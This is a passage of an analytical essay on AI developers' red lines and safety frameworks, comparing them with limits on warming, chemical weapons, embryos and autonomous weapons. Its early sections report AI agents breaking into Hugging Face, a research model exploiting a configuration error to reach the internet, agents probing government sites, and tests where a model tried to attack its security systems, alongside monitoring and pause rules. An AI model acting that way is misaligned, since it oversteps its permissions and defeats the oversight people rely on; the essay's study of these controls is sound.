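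The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards success. To resume it, OpenAI required stronger isolation from the internet and from its other systems. It also required automated monitoring of all such training, and of evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The monitors are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff are expected to pause the run if the alert concerns a critical security boundary and they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

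That last rule is somewhat like a red line, because uncertainty leads to a stop even if nobody has proved danger. But it applies to individual runs, so the company can keep operating after a run stops.

Whether OpenAI obeyed its own halt clause depends on how one reads "specified". In the same post that disclosed the problem, OpenAI announced stricter controls and allowed Astra work that met them to continue. If those controls amounted to a Critical standard, the halt ended as soon as it began; otherwise, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra and didn't. No outsider could settle this, because OpenAI had never published a Critical standard to compare the controls with.

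The formal rating came 25 days later, when OpenAI declared in a single document that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model was therefore never publicly rated Critical without also being cleared. A developer that is allowed to delay the rating until it is ready to clear the model can keep a halt clause from taking effect without breaking it, even if it acts in good faith, as OpenAI may well have done.

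OpenAI did have evidence, from tests it designed and ran itself, that Astra was better behaved. One set, built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation during which the Hugging Face break-in occurred, gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. When people deliberately tried to get round its refusals, Astra still let some forbidden hacking requests through. It refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, and OpenAI relied on further layers of protection to catch the rest.

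### The threshold or the break-in?

Reporters gave different causes for the August pause. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) tied it to the break-in, while Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) attributed the new safety practices to the finding about Astra. OpenAI cited both, along with rapid progress in its internal research.

The dates suggest that the break-in, rather than concern that Astra might be Critical, prompted the two-week pause. On 18 August OpenAI described the pause as finished and contrasted it with the large run that "remains on hold". If the pause was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. In its September post, the company wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to secure its systems. Axios also reported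 that in the first week of August, before the company announced anything about Astra, one of its engineers told a security conference that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

Although the incident stopped the training, the threshold also narrowed and slowed the work on one model, Astra. Because of the threshold, OpenAI stopped the Astra work that fell short of the new controls, extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and gave the model its strictest security. Axios reported that the framework required this slowdown. The hold on the largest run probably resulted from both the incident and the threshold, since it began after the break-in and concerned future versions of Astra.

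OpenAI's pause in frontier training in September had nothing to do with a threshold. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the pause with agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and the most advanced training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new containment before relying on it.

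The Critical threshold would not have prevented the break-in either. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model the company considered less dangerous. OpenAI had based its strictest line on the most a model could do, but its worst incident involved a model below that line, which it was not monitoring closely enough.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

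Anthropic's other test concerned its red lines on how customers could use its models. In July 2025 it had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was in use on classified military networks. The company's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which left no room for a supplier's own exceptions.

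Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, the day the company published its new scaling policy, and gave him until the evening of the 27th to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for companies through which a foreign adversary could sabotage American systems. It also threatened to compel the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. He announced on the 26th that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

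On the 27th, shortly before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the Pentagon formally confirmed the following week. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal respected much the same two limits, but it allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied heavily on existing law to define what was prohibited. After criticism, the company added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance.

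Anthropic sued in March. Its executives told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year, because customers who also worked for the Pentagon might leave. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. Neither was a final judgment on whether the government had acted lawfully.

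The company kept both limits throughout, though doing so hurt it. Only the limit on mass domestic surveillance was a red line in the strict sense, because Amodei's objection was about rights, which no improvement in the technology would answer. The limit on fully autonomous weapons was conditional. He objected to them because current AI was not reliable enough to control them, a problem that better engineering could solve. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove vital to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

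Neither limit is clearly about catastrophic risk. Autonomous weapons are a debatable case under the test applied earlier to the Global Call's examples, and surveillance fails it. The promise that Anthropic dropped that same week was solely about catastrophic risk.

### Why the limits on use held

The obvious explanation is that a company that refuses a use loses a customer, while one that stops at a capability line may have to stop competing. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon and keep training better models. A pause would have let rivals pass it, and a developer that falls behind loses customers, investors and researchers.

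The explanation needs revising, because the refusal risked far more than a contract. If billions in revenue were at risk, the possible loss was at least ten times the contract's maximum value. Amodei knew about the threatened designation before he refused, so a company concerned only with money might have given in.

Developers do sometimes stop while others carry on. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training twice in three months, accepting what it called "great cost and delays". It did so while both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Axios reported, Anthropic had maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But OpenAI's pauses were partial and short, and OpenAI decided when they ended. Under Anthropic's old policy, a pause at the higher levels would have lasted until the company achieved safeguards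 that might be impossible without a government's help. How long a pause lasts and who can end it seem to matter more than whether a developer pauses at all.

Clear wording doesn't explain the difference. "Fully autonomous" is about as vague as "meaningful assistance". A drone that chooses among targets inside an area an officer has marked on a map might or might not count as fully autonomous. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking is more precise than anything in the Pentagon dispute, but it produced the weaker response.

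The Pentagon's demand for a concession by a deadline may have mattered more. On Schelling's account, a party that yields to a threat invites the next one. Nobody had threatened Anthropic over its scaling policy, so the company could rewrite it when it chose and present the change as learning from experience. The Pentagon also made the dispute a public test of the company's character, with employees and customers watching, whereas few people outside the field follow revisions to a safety framework.

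Staff can also push a developer towards stopping. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. This pressure depends on people being alarmed, so it is more likely to produce a pause after a break-in than one triggered by a test score.

Anthropic justified dropping the pause by saying that one developer's restraint achieves little if others go ahead. The same was true of the Pentagon contract, which a competitor took over within hours, yet Anthropic held firm there. The two decisions can be reconciled, because Anthropic believed that falling behind competitors would make the world less safe, while losing a customer would not. But then the strength of a line depends on whether keeping it threatens the company's competitive position, as limits on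 dangerous capabilities usually will.

Three cases at two companies are too few to fully separate these explanations. Most plausibly, developers keep a line when the losses from keeping it have a foreseeable end and an outsider is openly pressing them to cross it. Neither condition usually holds for a capability threshold for catastrophic risk.

### Too rigid to keep, too easy to revise

Nobody should expect a developer to keep a line so strict that keeping it would ruin the company. A developer that reserves the right to revise its lines will be most tempted to do so when one is about to hurt its interests. Anthropic's policy had both problems in turn. No single company could have implemented the original safeguards for the highest levels, and Anthropic revised them shortly before they would have applied.

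Developers sometimes have good reason to revise their frameworks. Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy when language models were essentially chat programs, and an unrevised version would barely cover agents that break into other companies. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July showed that its framework focused too much on capability and too little on what happened inside its research systems, and correcting that is an improvement. But a company loosening a line for convenience would also talk about learning and realism, so outsiders have to judge each change on its merits.

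Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, treated the August pause as a guide for the future. According to Axios, she argued that slowing down should mean giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. This avoids an arbitrary number of weeks, but it returns to general language because the developer decides how much time is enough. Freedman warned that market pressure would influence that decision.

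In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, OpenAI says it now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, as in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". Developers would have to justify continuing each time, so the rule would not depend on identifying when a model becomes Critical. However, if the same company writes and accepts the case, the standard can weaken from one run to the next without any change in the rule.

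### Who may move a line, and when

One remedy is to schedule the reviews. A developer could promise to tighten its thresholds at any time but to loosen them only once a year, after six months' notice. Under that rule, the changes Anthropic announced in February 2026 would have taken effect in late August at the earliest. Any model that crossed the old research threshold before then would still have needed an affirmative case, and critics would have had time to respond before the change took effect.

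Six months is a long time in AI, and a company could be bound by a threshold that everyone agrees is wrong. That seems tolerable if the threshold is too cautious. But the company must also keep to the timetable under the pressure it is meant to resist. OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, which was a sort of schedule tied to an event instead of a date, but a model became Critical before the framework was updated.

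Another option is to require an outsider's approval. Anthropic has partly done this by requiring both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when a decision to proceed rests partly on the argument that a model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. That is a useful check on the excuse developers are most likely to abuse. The trust's newer power to approve outside reviewers is also useful, but weaker than a veto over changes to the thresholds. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by promising to use them.

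A trust that a company sets up for itself can be independent of management, but its trustees still care whether the company survives. A regulator has less reason to care. In Britain, the law forbids growing human embryos in laboratories beyond 14 days, and no laboratory can change that limit. Until a public body has similar authority over AI thresholds, outside approval will come from people the developer has chosen.

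The remaining proposal is to make thresholds conditional on rivals, so that a company stops if the others do. This removes the fear of being overtaken, and it is more honest than calling a promise unconditional and putting the exceptions in a footnote. Both companies have used such conditions mainly to allow themselves weaker safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. Anthropic's new policy also requires the company to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

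However, developers can all keep conditional promises without any of them pausing. Suppose three developers each promise to pause at a certain threshold if the other two pause. Every promise is kept if all three pause, but also if none does, because each is waiting for the others and the condition is never met. For all three to pause, they need a common trigger, so that nobody has to go first, and a way to check that the others have stopped. Several company leaders now ask governments for shared limits of this kind.

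## What happened to fixed limits in other fields

Shared limits on AI would be new, but people have set fixed limits on other dangers, and some are old enough that we can see their effects. Four are useful comparisons: the limits on global warming, the ban on chemical weapons, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos, and the limit that many countries are trying to put on autonomous weapons. The questions for each are whether the limit kept its subject on the agenda, whether it prevented what it prohibited, and what happened when it began to restrict what people wanted to do.

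| Limit | Kept its subject on the agenda? | Stopped the forbidden thing? | When it began to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of 2 °C, later also 1.5 °C | Yes, for three decades | Not for 1.5 °C, though expected warming has fallen | UN analysts began treating 1.5 °C as a level to return to |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Mostly, with terrible exceptions | Syria broke the ban, and other states disagreed about how to respond |
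| Embryos, 14 days | No, it settled the argument for decades | Yes, as far as anyone knows | The field's own guidelines relaxed it |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, since 2014 | No, because states have not agreed on it | Russia and the United States resisted it in advance |

Four hand-picked cases cannot show how often fixed limits succeed. These four are also famous, and a limit that everyone abandoned after two years would probably not have come to mind.

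### A ceiling on warming becomes a level to return to

In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not say where the danger began. In 1995 an advisory council to the German government proposed a limit of 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Germany and then the European Union adopted it, as did the UN climate talks in Cancún in 2010. Small island states wanted 1.5 °C. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries promised to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C.

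In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C* (2014), the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf traces the 2 °C limit to almost twenty years of debate among scientists and officials. In a reply printed in The New York Times' *getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), the political scientist David Victor argues that the science was equally consistent with many other goals. He says activists wanted one simple number, won agreement on it in Europe, where the forum was friendly, and then took it to the G8 and the UN. He adds that the Cancún text puts the number in a paragraph beginning "further recognizes", before the actions countries actually agreed to take.

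Victor's version is more encouraging for supporters of AI red lines, because it means a limit can spread without being based on a natural boundary. But the 2 °C limit took 15 years to get from the German council to Cancún, while the Global Call gave governments 15 months.

The climate agenda has broadened at least as much as the AI agenda. Countries now negotiate over adaptation to a warmer world, finance for poorer countries, and compensation for climate damage, known as "loss and damage". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), a guide to November's UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, also has headings for gender, farming and trade. The 1.5 °C limit has remained on the agenda. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the conference's main text, repeats the promise to pursue 1.5 °C and cites the harm from exceeding it as a reason to help countries adapt and recover.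 The limit strengthened the case of newcomers to the talks, so they had no reason to delete it.

But keeping the number did little to help cut emissions. The European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text, which did not clearly mention curbing fossil fuels, so the conference ended without an agreed text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for this in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They report that countries adopted weak decisions on finance, adaptation and a fair transition for workers, but could not agree on the programme for cutting emissions.

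That programme will be back next year anyway, because rule 16 of the talks' draft rules of procedure automatically puts any item that countries fail to finish on the agenda of the next session. AI summits have no such rule. If they had, the French hosts in 2025 would have had to deal with the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, even if only to say that they had none.

The year 2024 was the first to be more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, but the limit refers to an average over decades, which is now roughly 1.4 °C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called a breach "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). In the best case UNEP considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century and then has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100. This would require global emissions to fall by 45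 per cent between 2025 and 2035. If countries kept all their pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent.

UNEP also changed the path it uses to measure the emissions gap. Its 2025 report had compared pledges with a 1.5 °C path on which cuts began in 2020. Even if countries met their more ambitious pledges, which depend on conditions such as outside funding, emissions in 2035 would be 25 billion tonnes above that path. Against the new path, which starts in 2025 and allows the temporary breach, the gap is 16 billion tonnes, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). So more than a third of the gap disappeared without anyone cutting emissions. UNEP was open about the change, and nobody can still follow a path that began in 2020, but governments that missed the old target now have an easier one.

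In *Nature* in 2014, Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel had called the 2 °C goal unattainable and complained that it "allowed politicians to pretend that they are organizing for action", as UC San Diego's *‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’* quotes them. They argued that it also let governments ignore adaptation and didn't specify what each country should do. They wanted governments to track several "vital signs", such as ocean heat and the concentration of greenhouse gases, some of which governments and companies can influence more directly. Victor added that goals change behaviour when they come with indicators that respond to people's actions within a few years.

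Rahmstorf replied that policy needs a single measure of whether efforts are adequate. If scientists learn that the climate is more sensitive than they thought, governments can keep a temperature limit and adjust emissions, whereas a limit on concentrations might need renegotiating. He also thought the goal affordable, citing an estimate that meeting it would slow consumption growth by 0.06 percentage points a year, and warned that reopening the question would delay a deal by years. Climate Analytics' *Rebuttal of "Ditch the 2°C warming goal!"* likewise rejected the claims that the limit was out of reach and that nobody could translate it into emission limits for countries.

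Victor and Kennel were right that governments could endorse a firm number and do too little to meet it. They seem to have been wrong about adaptation, which has since become a large part of the talks with the temperature limits still in place. Expected warming has also fallen. Some projections made before the Paris Agreement were above 4 °C, while the Antalya draft gives about 2.6 °C if countries carry out their plans and UNEP expects 2.8 °C under current policies. Cheap solar power explains part of the improvement, and it is hard to know how much the limit contributed without a comparable decade that lacked one.

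Everyone contributes to warming, so no single country can be caught crossing the 1.5 °C limit, and the limit is therefore not a red line in the strict sense. Governments would have the same trouble if they capped the total yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, since every developer could argue that its own share was small. If they banned the release of models that can copy themselves, they could at least identify who had broken the rule.

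Another, more worrying difference is that nobody can plan to lose control of AI temporarily. With warming, the world may be able to exceed 1.5 °C and come back, although some of the damage would be permanent.

### A ban on chemical weapons that Syria broke

The ban on chemical weapons is the favourite precedent of people who want AI red lines. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of these weapons in war, and many countries kept stockpiles to retaliate with. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members, also bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring them "under any circumstances".

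The ban is clear partly because it defines a chemical weapon by its purpose instead of relying on a list of poisons. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but counts as a chemical weapon in a bomb. The definition also covers poisons that haven't been invented yet.

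An AI model is harder to classify by purpose, because the same copy can help one person design a vaccine and another make a poison, even if its developer never intended that. Defining a limit by purpose therefore suits red lines on how people use AI better than red lines on how AI behaves.

Verification starts when each member declares its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The member then destroys them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. By July 2023 members had destroyed everything they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, with the United States the last to finish. The convention also covers ordinary industry, sorting the most worrying chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have. Companies report production above certain amounts, and inspectors visit some of their plants.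 A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere on its territory, though no member has done so.

Members can update the lists without changing the ban. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, the year before. Segerie proposed much the same division of labour for AI.

Syria was the hardest case. It had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by August 2012, when President Barack Obama said that moving or using Syria's chemical weapons would cross a "red line" and change his calculations about intervening in its civil war. A year later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, while other estimates were in the hundreds.

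The British parliament voted against joining a military strike. Obama asked Congress to approve one, which it looked unlikely to do. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the Syrian government, which had denied responsibility for the attack, agreed. It joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

Critics say that Obama damaged American credibility by drawing a line and not enforcing it. His defenders answer that air strikes could not have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Both have a point, and the threat of a strike probably helped to produce the deal. But Syria had not declared all its chemical weapons. Its forces dropped chlorine on towns from 2014 onwards, and in April 2017 they attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin, killing more than 80 people. President Trump ordered a missile strike on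 a Syrian air base within days, and joined Britain and France in further strikes a year later. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

The American red line was one government's threat to respond, and it did not deter the Syrian government. The wider norm against chemical weapons held up better. Syria and Russia denied the attacks and opposed the investigators, and Russia used its UN veto to end one inquiry, but neither claimed that a government has the right to gas people. By lying about the attacks, they still treated the ban as a rule. That did little for the victims, but it kept the subject at the top of the agenda, and other governments never had to argue over whether sarin was forbidden.

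The lesson for AI is that a clear ban makes a violation hard to ignore if someone is responsible for investigating it. Nobody had that responsibility when the Fudan researchers announced that two models had crossed the Beijing line on self-replication.

The comparison also makes AI red lines look more promising than they are in other respects. Governments banned gas after it had killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, but AI red lines have to be in place before a catastrophe. Most armies could give up gas without losing much, because it is unreliable in the wind and protective equipment reduces its effect, but the abilities that make an AI system dangerous are often the ones its developer wants to sell. Violations would also be harder to detect, because a stolen model fits on a few disks, and inspectors failed to find all of Syria's chemicals even though chemicals can be weighed.

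### Fourteen days, while no laboratory could reach them

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, governments had to decide how long scientists could keep a human embryo growing in a dish. An American government ethics board suggested 14 days in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same in 1984. The British parliament made the limit law in 1990, and at least a dozen countries adopted it in laws or guidelines.

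At around fourteen days, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears in the embryo, marking the future axis of the body. After this the embryo can normally no longer split into twins. The Warnock committee acknowledged that development is continuous and that no stage matters more than all the others, but it thought the public needed a precise limit. Fourteen days was a good focal point in a gradual process, and negotiators have not found a similar one for self-improving AI.

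The limit was also easy to follow. For decades laboratories could rarely keep an embryo alive for much more than a week, so the rule didn't forbid anything they could actually do. In return, scientists got fairly secure permission to work on younger embryos. Part of the rule's appeal was that it let most politicians stop thinking about embryo research, so it did not keep the subject on the agenda.

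In 2016, teams at Rockefeller University in New York and the University of Cambridge grew embryos for 12 to 13 days. The 14-day rule worked as a red line should, because the teams ended the experiments to comply with it and gave up results they wanted. But within days of the announcement, commentators in *Nature* called for a review of the limit, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growth beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited work. The society set no new limit, but called for public discussion and said that specialist committees could consider longer experiments case by case where the public and the law supported it.

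So the rule lasted 37 years while it restricted scientists' work almost not at all, and then about five more years in the field's own guidelines once it did. Anthropic likewise revised its policy shortly before the strictest requirements would have applied. There were real arguments for both changes. For example, scientists know little about the third and fourth weeks of embryo development, when some miscarriages and birth defects begin. But in both cases the people making the change also wanted to continue the work.

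The society could not change British law, so the 14-day limit there is still in force and has outlasted the one that needed only the profession's agreement. In 2024 the country's fertility regulator proposed extending the legal limit to 28 days, which parliament would have to approve.

The rule also left a gap, because scientists can now assemble stem cells into structures that resemble embryos. In 2023 a team in Israel reported models similar to an embryo at 14 days. No egg or sperm was involved, so laws that count the days from fertilisation do not clearly apply. AI developers could find similar gaps. A ban on a system copying itself, for example, might not cover one that trains a smaller system to do the same job.

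For AI, this case suggests that a limit is easiest to agree on before anyone can cross it, and that early agreement is poor evidence that people will obey it later. The early limit was still worth having, because scientists in 2016 knew where to stop and those who wanted to go further had to argue for it publicly.

The embryo rule is mostly easier to keep than a limit on AI would be. It is easy to tell when an embryo has reached 14 days, but a company may need months to find out what its model can do. Embryo scientists depend on licences and public grants, and a laboratory that waits a year loses some prestige but not its whole business. The rule also deals with a different kind of danger. It protects the embryo and public trust, and growing an embryo past 14 days does not endanger anyone outside the laboratory.

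### Autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These talks have run longer than those on any other AI red line and involve many of the same governments.

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the most popular plan for regulating autonomous weapons, which has two tiers. Governments would prohibit the weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the laws of war, and put limits and requirements on all the others. This combines a red line with ordinary regulation. But using a weapon in breach of the laws of war is already illegal, so the prohibition adds little until states say which weapons it covers, and they disagree about that.

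The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The rule against targeting people is fairly clear, but lawyers would argue for years over what counts as adequate understanding.

In 2025 the negotiators spent much of their time on definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those who wanted to keep the word "lethal". Most others wanted to drop it, because keeping it might let weapons that only injure people or wreck property escape the rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested keeping the word and adding that weapons without lethal effects were not excluded. This proposal won wide support.

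India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets by themselves. Most states objected that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the rules. For instance, the rules might then not cover a drone that picks its victims from a list drawn up by an officer. Bruun and colleagues think these seemingly technical disputes come from a deeper disagreement about how many weapons the rules should cover.

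The negotiators made more progress with a vaguer phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states endorsed it, partly because it lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances. India and Israel still had reservations, and the United States denied that existing law requires such control.

The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026. In September the group adopted a report that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls heavily watered down. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but he gives a detailed account of what happened to the wording at the review conference in November.

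Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on new rules, and a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegates had added alternatives beside each of its main terms. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the text contained only a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

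The convention's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions", so the delegates had deleted, more or less, its title.

Here the specific words were deleted first and the general ones survived, the opposite of what supporters of red lines predict. People noticed the deletion, since Løvold could report which words were removed, when and at whose request. Being noticed did not protect the words, because Russia was willing to take the blame. The United States had also opposed binding rules, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) had predicted.

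NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries now have until 2028 to work out rules on autonomous weapons, which may be binding or optional. António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complaining that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year". Autonomous weapons have never been in danger of falling off the agenda, but states still have not agreed to limit them.

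The consensus rule is not the whole explanation, because countries agreed under the same convention in 1995 to ban blinding lasers, before armies had deployed them. That ban covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and leaves armies free to use others, for example to measure distances. Few governments badly wanted the banned lasers. The nuclear understanding between the United States and China was also narrow and required little sacrifice from either country.

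Supporters of a treaty can also take the issue to another forum, as Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urges. The UN General Assembly can act without consensus, and willing states wrote the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the UN.

A ban on AI systems that escape human control might be easier to negotiate than one on autonomous weapons. A general may want a drone that picks its own targets, but no government wants an AI system that ignores its orders, so in principle they all share an interest in a ban. But an effective ban would also have to cover abilities that fall short of loss of control, and governments do want some of those. A treaty without the main military powers can still get minefields cleared and make a weapon disreputable, but it would offer much less protection against a system that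 escapes human control in a country that never signed.

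## What specific prohibitions gain and lose in support

Russia and the United States resisted limits on autonomous weapons that would have restricted their own armies. Public appeals about AI can meet a similar problem, since people who sign a general warning may refuse to sign one that specifies what has to stop. Others may sign only because it is specific. Four appeals published between 2023 and 2026 differ considerably in how specific they are.

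### Four appeals

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories of the Global Call of September 2025 asked for prohibitions, but the text they signed didn't name any. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

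*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, came out on 28 July 2026. The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

| Appeal | Request | Signatures | Who signed | Who stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for a danger | More than 350 at launch | AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Meta's leaders |
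| Global Call, September 2025 | Prohibitions, still to be chosen, by the end of 2026 | More than 300 people and 90 organisations by July 2026 | Nobel laureates, former heads of state, campaign groups, some AI company staff | Heads of the leading American developers |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | One prohibition, with conditions for lifting it | 71,390 by July 2026 | AI scientists, celebrities, political figures from left and right, the public | Heads of the leading American developers |
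| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for a possible slowdown | 1,324 within days | AI company staff, including Anthropic's chief executive | Staff of xAI |

Even the ban on superintelligence is not a red line in the strict sense, because governments could lift it once there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and "strong public buy-in". The institute did not say how to measure either. A developer also might not know before training a model whether it would outperform everyone at nearly everything. But the statement is still specific about what should stop, and the head of a company trying to build superintelligence could hardly sign it.

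### What the counts cannot show

The Future of Life Institute's appeal, which names a specific prohibition, has about 200 times as many signatures as Roose (2023) counted on the extinction statement at its launch, in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. But the organisers of such appeals set very different rules for signing. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory of the extinction statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* invite only people and groups "of significant standing or achievement", and review every submission. The Future of Life Institute collected signatures from the general public and added 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

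Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and they could do so anonymously. By the first evening, 1,134 had signed, 267 of them without giving their names, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison, a software developer, later found 1,324 signatories on the letter's website.

Timing and organisers differed too. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. An employee risks much less by signing a letter that the employer helped shape than by signing one that would forbid the employer's main project.

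Following the same people from one appeal to the next is more informative. Hinton and Bengio signed the first three and could not have signed the fourth. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the first and the last, but neither of the two that asked for prohibitions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which fits this pattern. The content of the appeals therefore probably mattered more to him than their timing or organiser.

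Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, signed both the Global Call and the employees' letter. As companies, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed only the letter.

One developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), signed the Global Call as an organisation, although it had published no safety framework of its own by December 2025. A company could apparently do very little and still support prohibitions that nobody had yet chosen.

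### What the employees left unsaid

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter says about as much as it could without losing important signatories. He notes that its drafters asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, and wrote of "pacing" development, avoiding words such as "pause" and "shutdown". They also did not spell out the full danger, so people could sign without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was.

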